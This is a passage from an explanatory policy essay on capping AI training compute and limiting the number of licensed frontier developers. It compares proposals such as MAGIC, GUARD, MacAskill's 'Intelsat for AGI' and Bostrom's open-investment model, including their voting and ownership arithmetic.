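# Limiting the number of licensed frontier AI developers under a compute cap

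## What a compute cap, a licence and a limit on numbers each restrict

A compute cap is a legal maximum on the amount of computation that a developer may use to train a single AI model. Several groups have proposed one, usually as part of a treaty, to stop companies and states from building systems that nobody yet knows how to control. A cap does not limit how many organisations may train just below the maximum, so some proposals also restrict who may train there. The proposed restrictions are a short list of licences, a division of the permitted training among states, larger runs for some developers than for others, or a single project that many states own together. Some critics of the short list would license every developer that meets a safety standard, others want a prohibition with no exceptions, and others want no mandatory limit.

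### What the cap counts

Training a model means passing data through a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and adjusting them until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. The similar term FLOP per second (FLOP/s) refers to the speed of computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

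Regulators like training compute as a measure because they can estimate it before training starts and check it afterwards, and because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities. But it is a proxy, since two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in capability, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

There is also no agreed way to count training compute. According to the same article, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act uses a cumulative total that includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who proposes a cap, goes further and counts every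 computation that could have changed the finished model. If a small model learned from the outputs of a large one, he also counts the large model's training. He does not count trial models that a human looked at and discarded.

Differences in how compute is counted, which are a nuisance under a reporting rule, determine whether a model is legal under a cap. For example, a developer might use 9×10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 3×10²⁵ on later stages when the cap is 10²⁶. The model is legal on the usual count, which leaves out the later stages, but 20% over the cap on the European count, which includes them.

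A cap also differs from a threshold, which triggers duties such as reporting or safety tests when a developer crosses it. Crossing a cap is illegal. Many proposals use both, regulating the range between them. Here, "the ceiling" means the level of the cap, and "near the ceiling" means the range just below it, where the largest legal models are. A tiered threshold puts stricter rules on larger runs but treats every developer alike, while a tiered cap sets different maximums for different developers or states.

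### Licences, and a fixed number of them

A licence is an authority's permission for a named developer to train near the compute cap, on stated conditions. The conditions might cover security against theft, outside testing, or a safety plan that the authority approves in advance.

Under open licensing, every applicant that meets the conditions receives a licence, as with driving licences. Under a numerical limit, the authority first sets a maximum number of licences, as some cities do with taxi permits, so an applicant can meet every condition and still be refused.

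Open licensing and a limit on numbers can look alike for a while. If the conditions are expensive enough to meet, open licensing may leave only four or five developers. But that number depends on the standard, and it rises if another firm raises the money and builds the secure facility. The authority also has to justify refusals differently. Under open licensing it can point to something the applicant lacks, but if it refuses a fourth qualified applicant for three licences, it has to explain why the other three have a better claim. If the applicant is a state, it has to explain this to a government.

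### Three developers or thirty

Call the cap C, the number of developers N, and the number of runs each developer makes in a year k. If every run goes right up to the ceiling, the training that the rules permit in a year is

N × k × C

and a cap fixes only the last of these.

A plausible value for C is 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure in two of the proposals below. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that the largest data centre operating in late 2025 could do more than twenty GPT-4-sized runs a month. That is about 5×10²⁷ FLOP a year, or five runs at the cap if the site did nothing else. If each developer has one such site, k is 5.

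| Case | N | k | C (FLOP) | Models a year | Permitted training a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 3 | 5 | 10²⁷ | 15 | 1.5×10²⁸ |
| Thirty developers | 30 | 5 | 10²⁷ | 150 | 1.5×10²⁹ |
| Thirty developers, cap ten times lower | 30 | 50 | 10²⁶ | 1,500 | 1.5×10²⁹ |
| Three developers that own the hardware of thirty | 3 | 50 | 10²⁷ | 150 | 1.5×10²⁹ |

The first two rows have the same cap, so a regulator who watched only the size of training runs would see no difference between them. But the second row has ten times as much training, and thirty organisations hold models at the cap instead of three. Someone could steal or leak the weights from any of these organisations, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's consent.

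In the third row, lowering the cap tenfold doesn't reduce the total, because each developer can use the same chips for ten times as many smaller runs. If H is the computation one developer's hardware can do in a year, then k can be as high as H/C, so C cancels and the total can reach N × H whatever the cap. The lower cap does limit each model to 10²⁶ FLOP.

A limit on the number of developers does not cap the total amount of training either, as the last row shows. If three licensed developers buy or rent the chips that thirty would have used, the world does as much training as before, but fewer organisations hold the results. A rule that caps the total has to restrict hardware or yearly training directly, for instance through national quotas, which assign each state a share of the chips, the training compute or the licences.

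Real values of k are lower than this, since developers use most of their chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to serving customers and the rest to research and training. In 2024, most of the compute for research and training went to experiments rather than final runs. A per-run cap hardly restricts those experiments. The final run can even shrink while the whole development effort grows, as probably happened between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

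The number of licensed developers is also only a lower bound on the number of places to guard. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so one developer's weights may be stored in several other companies' data centres.

### What any design has to settle

Anyone who wants to limit the number of licensed frontier developers has to answer at least five questions, and most of the disagreement in later sections is about the answers.

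- What does the licence attach to? It could be a firm, a state or a site. A licence for a firm raises the question of what happens when the firm merges or splits. With a licence for a state, the government picks its own developers, and outsiders may never learn how. A site is the easiest thing for an inspector to count, but it need not correspond to one developer: SpaceX now rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI unit.
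- How many licences are there? One licence for a pooled project, meaning a single effort that several states own, fund and govern together, is the limiting case.
- Who receives them first? The simplest answer is grandfathering, which gives the licences to whoever is already training at that level when the rule begins. It rewards the firms that raced hardest. The alternatives include auctions, lotteries and quotas by country.
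- What is the entry rule, the procedure by which a developer outside the group can join? It matters most to late entrants, the firms and states that were not at the frontier when the limit was agreed. The group might admit a newcomer only when a member leaves, or whenever a newcomer passes a test, or by a vote of the existing members, who have an obvious interest in voting no.
- When does it expire? A licence for two years and a licence with no end date are very different grants, even if the conditions are word for word the same. The limit itself also needs a date, or a stated condition, at which the parties review it.

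An equal ban prohibits training above a limit and exempts no state, company or international body. It avoids most of these questions because there are no licences to hand out above the limit. Like every design here, it still needs enforcement. Nearly all of the designs rely on chip tracking, which records where advanced AI chips are and who controls them so that inspectors can detect undeclared training.

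### Where the proposals put the ceiling

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found compute limits in four, all from 2025. The four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column of the table compares each ceiling with the training compute of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Grok 4's training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest that Epoch AI lists as known.

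| Proposal | Regulated from (FLOP) | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Ceiling compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² (monitoring) | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10²⁵ | 1/50 |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁷ | 2 times |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ (licence or registration) | 10²⁷ | 2 times |

Koopmanschap and Barten class Aguirre's regulated range as a licensing regime. Under his own appendix, developers would register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, but prior approval would depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence instead of a FLOP figure. Miotti is associated with two sets of limits, one in *A Narrow Path* and one in a draft treaty that he co-wrote, published in November 2023. The draft treaty has a regulated range from 10²¹ FLOP and a prohibition above 10²⁴, so its ceiling is a thousand times lower than the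 one in *A Narrow Path*. Scher and colleagues add a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of a finished model.

Two of the proposals also limit speed. Aguirre would prohibit running a model at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and *A Narrow Path* has a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the 10¹⁹ limit applies to training clusters, it is by far the stricter of the document's two rules, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at that speed would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years.

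The ceilings are so far apart that they amount to different policies. A ceiling of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ is below the compute used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model, so it would outlaw any new run on that scale. A ceiling of 10²⁷ is above every training run with a published estimate in Epoch AI's list, but the largest actual run may already exceed it. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest run would have passed 10²⁷ some months after Grok 4 appeared in mid-2025. A LessWrong essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, offers an outsider's guess that one 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, took 1.3×10²⁷, but Anthropic has disclosed no such figure.

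Anthropic, however, has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, as quoted in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A few models may have used much more. But some of the year's strongest systems would have been legal under the two higher ceilings, using at most a tenth of the compute allowed.

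The height of the ceiling also determines how many developers want a licence. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP had 33 entries from a dozen developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States, ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China, Mistral in France, and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Several of the compute estimates are rough, but with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP and three licences, about nine of these organisations would have lost the right to train models of a size they had already trained. A higher ceiling would affect fewer developers, but only for a time. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across scenarios,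 and more than 200 by 2030. These are counts of models, and one developer may account for several, but they suggest that a list of licensed developers that matches the frontier when it is drawn up will look much too short a few years later.

### The position in late 2026

Five American developers lead in computing power. Epoch AI measures their capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. The comparison leaves out Chinese developers, but they clearly have far less hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch AI's ownership data, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier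 AI chips to China, though the owners of many others are unknown. If a limited number of licences were allocated by hardware alone, the first five would therefore go to American companies.

Existing law mostly uses compute to identify which models need closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risks" and gives their developers extra duties such as evaluation and incident reporting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. None of the three set a maximum size for a training run or a maximum number of developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that regulators should use a threshold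 to trigger closer scrutiny of a model, not as a conclusive measure of its danger.

In September 2026 a group of national leaders published a joint statement, reproduced in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September, and from 21 countries a day later. Neither the United States nor China had signed by 22 September, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when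 capability thresholds are crossed". Those thresholds concern what a model can do, and the statement contains no cap on compute, no licence and no limit on the number of developers. It calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and any short list of licensed developers would have to be reconciled with that aim.

On 9 November, a smaller group of nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies signed the more detailed *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers that signed committed to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training. The declaration has no compute cap, licence or limit on the number of developers either. Of the five developers with the most computing power, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed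 it.

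## One pooled project as the only licensed developer

Some proposals limit the number of licensed developers to one. They give the licence to a pooled project instead of a company, and they prohibit everyone else from training at the same level.

### Why one developer

One argument for licensing a single developer is that, with no competitors, it can adopt safer designs without losing its position. Keeping an AI system off the internet or limiting its computing power makes it safer but less useful. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, expect that among competing developers "unsafe systems will be favored".

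A single project can also pause development. The philosopher William MacAskill gives this advantage the most weight in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He wants its developer to have "breathing space to slow AI development down" during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the AI research and progress speeds up sharply. He thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable then, but a firm whose rival is two months behind would risk losing its lead. He adds that a monopoly makes the model weights easier to secure and lets the developer hold back particularly dangerous uses of AI.

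A project run by the United States alone would have all of these advantages. Having several states run it together is supposed to add a safeguard against dictatorship. MacAskill argues that each member will demand checks and balances because it fears the others. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so relying on a group of them is safer than relying on any one.

MacAskill also lists drawbacks. A multinational body may be so bureaucratic that it falls behind its competitors, or so incompetent that it loses control of what it builds. Secrets can leak from more places when more states have access. A single project also concentrates power more than well-regulated private firms would. He prefers the pooled project only tentatively, and he links to a comparison of overlapping considerations that tentatively reached the opposite conclusion.

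A pooled project has these advantages only if everyone else stops developing frontier AI. Every design of this kind therefore needs both a laboratory and a ban on other developers, and the ban is the harder part.

### MAGIC and GUARD

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, is the purest version of this idea. A single secure facility would hold a worldwide monopoly on training above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would check each other's compliance. Later they would track chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or cheated.

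Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build something equally capable that they could prove safe. They would move on to slightly stronger systems only if they succeeded. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The computers would have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate compartments, sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues give Singapore as an example of a suitable host because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

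Ordinary members would not get the models. The paper recommends "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research", so a late entrant would receive the laboratory's products and some influence over its direction. The first products would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost little to share. Profits from general-purpose systems would follow much later, if at all. This would offer little to a government that already has a strong AI industry, and the paper does not address political feasibility.

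The paper also concedes that one laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches. It mentions a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would be somewhat less secure and harder to control. It further concedes that safety research could backfire. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model and the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models they had.

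A further problem is that MAGIC would decide how far its own monopoly extends. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, gives MAGIC the job of setting and updating the threshold above which only MAGIC may train. A regulator certified by MAGIC would review each project in a regulated range below that threshold. MAGIC would therefore enlarge its monopoly each time it lowered the threshold. There are good reasons to lower it as algorithms improve, and Hausenloy and colleagues recommend doing so, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether MAGIC was acting out of caution or to expand its control. It would be simple enough to give the decision to a separate body.

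Other proposals also give one project the exclusive right to develop AI above a threshold, but the thresholds differ. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes Bilge's proposal for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory with the sole right to train above 10²³ FLOP. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* uses levels of risk instead of compute. States would license higher-risk AI under common standards, and only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI. The table also includes MacAskill's project, described in the next part.

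| Design | Exclusive to the project above | Prohibited even to the project above |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory (Bilge) | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ FLOP | no fixed limit |
| Framework Convention | "very high-risk" AI | "extreme risk", until adequate safety measures exist |
| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | 10²⁷ FLOP, unless it approves others | no fixed limit |

The difference in the last column is important. Bilge's laboratory would have to stop at 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, barely above the estimate for GPT-4, so its monopoly would cover only a limited range of compute. MAGIC would be limited only by its own judgement of safety, which is why some supporters of a compute cap reject the exemption altogether.

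GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, comes from *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI first published in 2024. In the first of the plan's three phases, countries pass laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they set up international bodies so that the arrangement survives rivalry between states. This phase includes GUARD, a joint laboratory with a ban on competitors. The third phase is for developing a science of controllable AI.

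*A Narrow Path* differs from MAGIC mainly in the order of its steps. Under MAGIC, the laboratory and the moratorium start together, and a share in the laboratory's output is one reason to sign. Under *A Narrow Path*, the first restrictions have to hold before GUARD exists, so they can survive if negotiations over GUARD collapse. But governments would spend some years enforcing them without any benefits from a joint laboratory.

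### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan is much more specific, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. His project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. China is not a founder either, since he presumes the United States would refuse to include it.

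Ownership would be divided as follows:

- The United States holds 52%.
- The other eight founders hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", meaning those that keep the rules whether or not they join, share 10%. Half of this goes out equally per country and half by population.
- The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to later members, including companies and individuals.

The entry rule is fairly generous. Any country, and any company worth more than a trillion dollars, may join by buying shares and accepting the rules, unless a two-thirds vote keeps it out. Late entrants can buy only a minority stake.

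The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MAGIC's researchers would begin at a level that others had already reached and go slowly, whereas MacAskill wants the project to get far ahead first so that it can go slowly at the crucial moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and says he would "gladly trade" that for more control. The trade is good only if the project really does slow down when the time comes, and by then, on his estimate, its members will have spent something like a trillion dollars on a single run.

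It is less clear how complete the monopoly would be. In his summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. In the more detailed plan, they stop training frontier models for AI research and development. In the draft treaty, they may still train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to automate AI research in any meaningful way. Under the treaty, the project would therefore be both a developer and a licensing authority, ruling on its competitors' applications.

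The 10²⁷ FLOP threshold also leaves a lot of room below it, as Anthropic's 2026 models show, so companies could keep racing each other with models close to the frontier. MacAskill would let the project change the threshold as algorithms improve, and it would probably have to lower it immediately.

Several of the safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States, for political reasons and because electricity is cheap there, and the rest would be in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

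A single site is easier to defend against thieves, but the host country can seize it. Spreading the hardware over several countries makes seizure harder but gives thieves more places to try, so it loses some of the security that was supposed to come from having one project. The split weights don't fully solve this. Unless the chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs, somebody has to decrypt the weights to use it, and whoever controls the building then has a chance to copy them.

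The kill switches are also a crude control. If each founder can use one alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project, and if several must agree, they may act too late. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the plan with fuller footnotes, MacAskill (2026) concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". His softer alternative is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the chips.

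Countries outside the project get something if they give up frontier training. To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and must not have attacked the members, by cyberattack or otherwise. In return it receives:

- part of the profits
- paid access to those models that the project opens to outsiders
- the right to trade in AI products
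- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a promised "fair share of newly-valuable resources"

Countries that refuse are cut out of all AI-related trade. The right to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better) is listed only as a benefit of full membership. A country that follows every rule but doesn't join would therefore depend on the members for advanced AI hardware as well as models. The members would also decide, again by a two-thirds vote, whether that country was still in good standing.

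### Counting the votes

Votes follow equity, and a simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States can decide those alone, as MacAskill intends. The allies are supposed to have influence over major decisions, which include choosing the contractor, setting limits on the model's values, deploying a model, releasing weights and amending the treaty. In his summary, these need both two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

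The first condition is only narrowly met, because the American 52% and the other founders' 15% add up to 67%, a third of a percentage point above two thirds. If every share carries a vote, the founders can pass a major decision alone only if they are nearly unanimous. The founders other than the United States hold about 1.9% each on average, so if an average one voted against, the rest would need votes from later members.

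The second condition requires six of the nine founders to agree, regardless of the size of their holdings, so any four can block a decision. Either the four chipmaking countries or the four smaller Five Eyes countries could do this together.

But only countries can vote, so any part of the 23% that companies or individuals buy carries no votes. The 10% for countries in good standing probably carries no votes either, at least when held by countries that have not joined, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership. If votes are proportional to voting equity, the American share of the vote rises well above 52%.

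| Shares that carry votes | Voting total | US share of votes | US and other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All but the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All but the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the United States has two thirds of the votes on its own. The project would start in one of those rows, because it sells the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably do not vote. It could also stay there, because if the 10% does not vote, the United States keeps its two thirds as long as companies, individuals and unsold stock account for at least 12 of the 23 points.

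Under the summary's rules this would not matter much, because six founders would still have to agree. The draft treaty leaves out that condition, on which the allies' whole protection depends, and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Read literally, it would let the United States amend the treaty alone. This is surely an oversight, since Forethought's summary gives the United States "52% of votes" and describes "meaningful constraints on US power" in the most important decisions. It could easily be repaired by restoring the founders' condition or by setting votes separately from equity.

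### "Unrepresentative and unjust"

The nine founding countries would hold two thirds of the equity, though they have less than a tenth of the world's people. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive a little under 1% of the equity from the shares set aside for countries in good standing. A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy more shares to qualify.

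MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and writes that "we aren't happy about this". He argues that the plan may still be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, when the likely alternative is one country making all the decisions. In a footnote, he says this assumes that the plan needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence than the plan gives it.

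The reply is reasonable if those assumptions hold, but it depends on bargaining power, which changes. MacAskill himself thinks the other founders have a lot of it. They could refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project. If those threats are credible, 52% looks like an opening offer, but otherwise it is hard to see why the United States would accept kill switches in foreign hands. He suggests the threats might not need to be very credible because the plan requires so little of the United States, but for the same reason it does little for everyone else.

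He thinks such a project is most likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, and he thinks they probably won't. He has also "become more hesitant" about the idea since first writing the plan. He now thinks it more likely than he did that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Both possibilities weaken the argument for a monopoly, which is most useful when progress is too fast for anyone else to keep up.

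### What happened to Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how Intelsat began. In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company mandated to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States had the technology to do it alone, but it chose partners mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in the developing world, and because the alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries.

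The negotiations were quick. The United States dealt with a small group of allies instead of going through the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delay and demands for one vote per country. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states signed an interim agreement. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

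Votes depended on use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic, and the United States began with 60.1%. Its share could fall as others joined, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe alone could delay such a decision but not stop it.

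This rule is better drafted than MacAskill's because it required a fixed number of votes beyond the American ones, so the United States needed allies however large its own share was. Under a flat two-thirds rule, the United States could decide alone if it held two-thirds of the votes.

In return for favourable interim terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them later. The definitive agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT also lost its role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979. MacAskill's proposal copies the two stages, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. But in 1964 all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI grows over time, the United States may be less willing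 to accept the same deal. A country that controlled the first AGI might also feel little pressure to keep its promise.

Intelsat's monopoly did not last. The interim agreement ruled out separate regional systems, but the definitive one included a procedure for setting them up. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and stayed small. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat followed in the 1980s. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took over the telephone traffic between fixed points. With prices falling and the Cold War over, the rich countries lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

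Intelsat's record counts as a success for satellites, since it kept a near-monopoly on international service for over a decade and by the end people could choose between several good networks. It is much less encouraging for AGI, because a rival project would bring back the race that the monopoly was supposed to end, whereas a rival satellite network only took some of Intelsat's customers. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, Hadshar credits MacAskill with the point that countries inside a shared project lose their incentive to develop frontier AI themselves, but Intelsat's European members still built Eutelsat.

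Two other differences count against the analogy. Armed forces kept their own classified satellites throughout, so Intelsat only ever had a civilian monopoly. AGI would have far more military use, and exempting military projects would leave the most dangerous competition in place. Intelsat was also early enough to pre-empt AT&T, whereas the leading AI companies already have the hardware, staff and customers. However, the United States relied on no ally for its satellite technology, but for AI chips it depends on Taiwan's factories and on Dutch machines that nobody else can currently make. Forethought thinks this dependence could make a deal suit both sides, but might also make it take longer than two years.

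### Sharing the work, or only the ownership

Tom Davidson, also a researcher at Forethought, has suggested a way to limit the monopoly's scope. His "Pre-Training Project" would be the only organisation allowed to scale up pre-training. Its only other work would be to assess its models for catastrophic risks and do whatever further training those two jobs required. More than five private companies would adapt the resulting model, build products and sell access. The project could not charge monopoly prices for AI services or use its profits for lobbying, and Western developers would not race each other in pre-training.

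The division is clear in principle, but Davidson says more work is needed to show whether anyone could hold the project to its limits. One difficulty is that the project would still train AI agents to do its own research, so the most powerful systems might be ones that no outside company ever saw. Another is that competition would move to the later stages of training, which have become more important since GPT-4. If the companies need copies of the weights for this work, more than five places would again need guarding. The project could avoid that by letting them train on its own computers, but then it would have a good view of everything its customers were doing.

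In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of their host country, with people and governments all over the world buying shares in them. He presents versions with one company and with several, and does not choose between them. In the one-company version, the host government could help the company gain a large lead, for instance by restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. This proposal can therefore also amount to a limit of one developer, reached by favouring a single firm instead of by treaty.

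The aim is to give powerful outsiders a stake in the leading company. A government that owned shares would profit from the company's success and have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals to buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. He also trusts property law, which courts have tested for centuries, more than a governance scheme created for this purpose. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, and some of the data centres would be abroad, where other countries could seize them if the host broke that promise.

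A few shareholders could still control a widely owned project. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each and a special class for founders and other key parties has 1,000. If the special class made up 1% of the shares, it would have 91% of the votes. He stresses that the numbers are only an example and that votes, too, should ideally be spread widely. But today's founders and early investors would keep the shares they already own, which amounts to grandfathering.

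Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than a project owned by one country. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a nationalised project and nobody else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world.

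A pooled project does better on the same measure. If each country divided its stake in Intelsat for AGI equally among its people, the figure would be roughly 0.6 to 0.85, depending on whether governments or a few rich investors bought the 23% for sale. Equal division within countries is an optimistic assumption, as Bostrom says of his own American case. Even so, the comparison suggests that open investment is fairer than nationalisation but not fairer than MacAskill's plan, despite that plan's injustice. Open investment does have the advantages that it is close to how AI companies already work and needs no treaty to begin. In a later version, Bostrom says that he offers it less from conviction than because it seems useful to have the option worked out for comparison.

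## A few licensed developers, with higher caps for some

Several designs would limit the frontier to a handful of developers. Some would apply the same compute cap to all of them, while others would allow a favoured group larger training runs. These designs fall between a single pooled project, which would require every government to rely on one organisation, and no limit on the number of developers, which would leave inspectors with more developers to watch each year.

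### Why more than one, and why only a few

Developers of similar strength can check one another. If one hides a dangerous result, another may notice, because it trains comparable models and knows what they can do. Customers and governments can also switch to another developer. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, similarly write in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that a monopoly has no rival that could expose what it hides.

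A similar argument applies to governments. With two or three projects under different governments, neither China nor the United States would have to trust a body in which the other holds most of the votes. The drawback is that each government would keep a project it could use to break the agreement. The projects would also still compete on anything the cap doesn't cover.

The main reason to license only a few developers is that fewer are easier to inspect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that international rules can concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies, each of which makes one or two frontier runs a year. That makes 5 to 20 runs a year to examine, each of which takes months. Thirty developers working at the same rate would make 30 to 60. If there is no inspectorate that everyone trusts and the developers (or their governments)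 have to inspect each other, N developers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three developers, 10 for five, and 435 for thirty.

Mutual checking also requires developers to be at roughly the same level. A developer two years behind can't judge what the leader has built, and one slightly ahead may refuse to let others inspect its work.

### The same rule for everyone, or different ceilings

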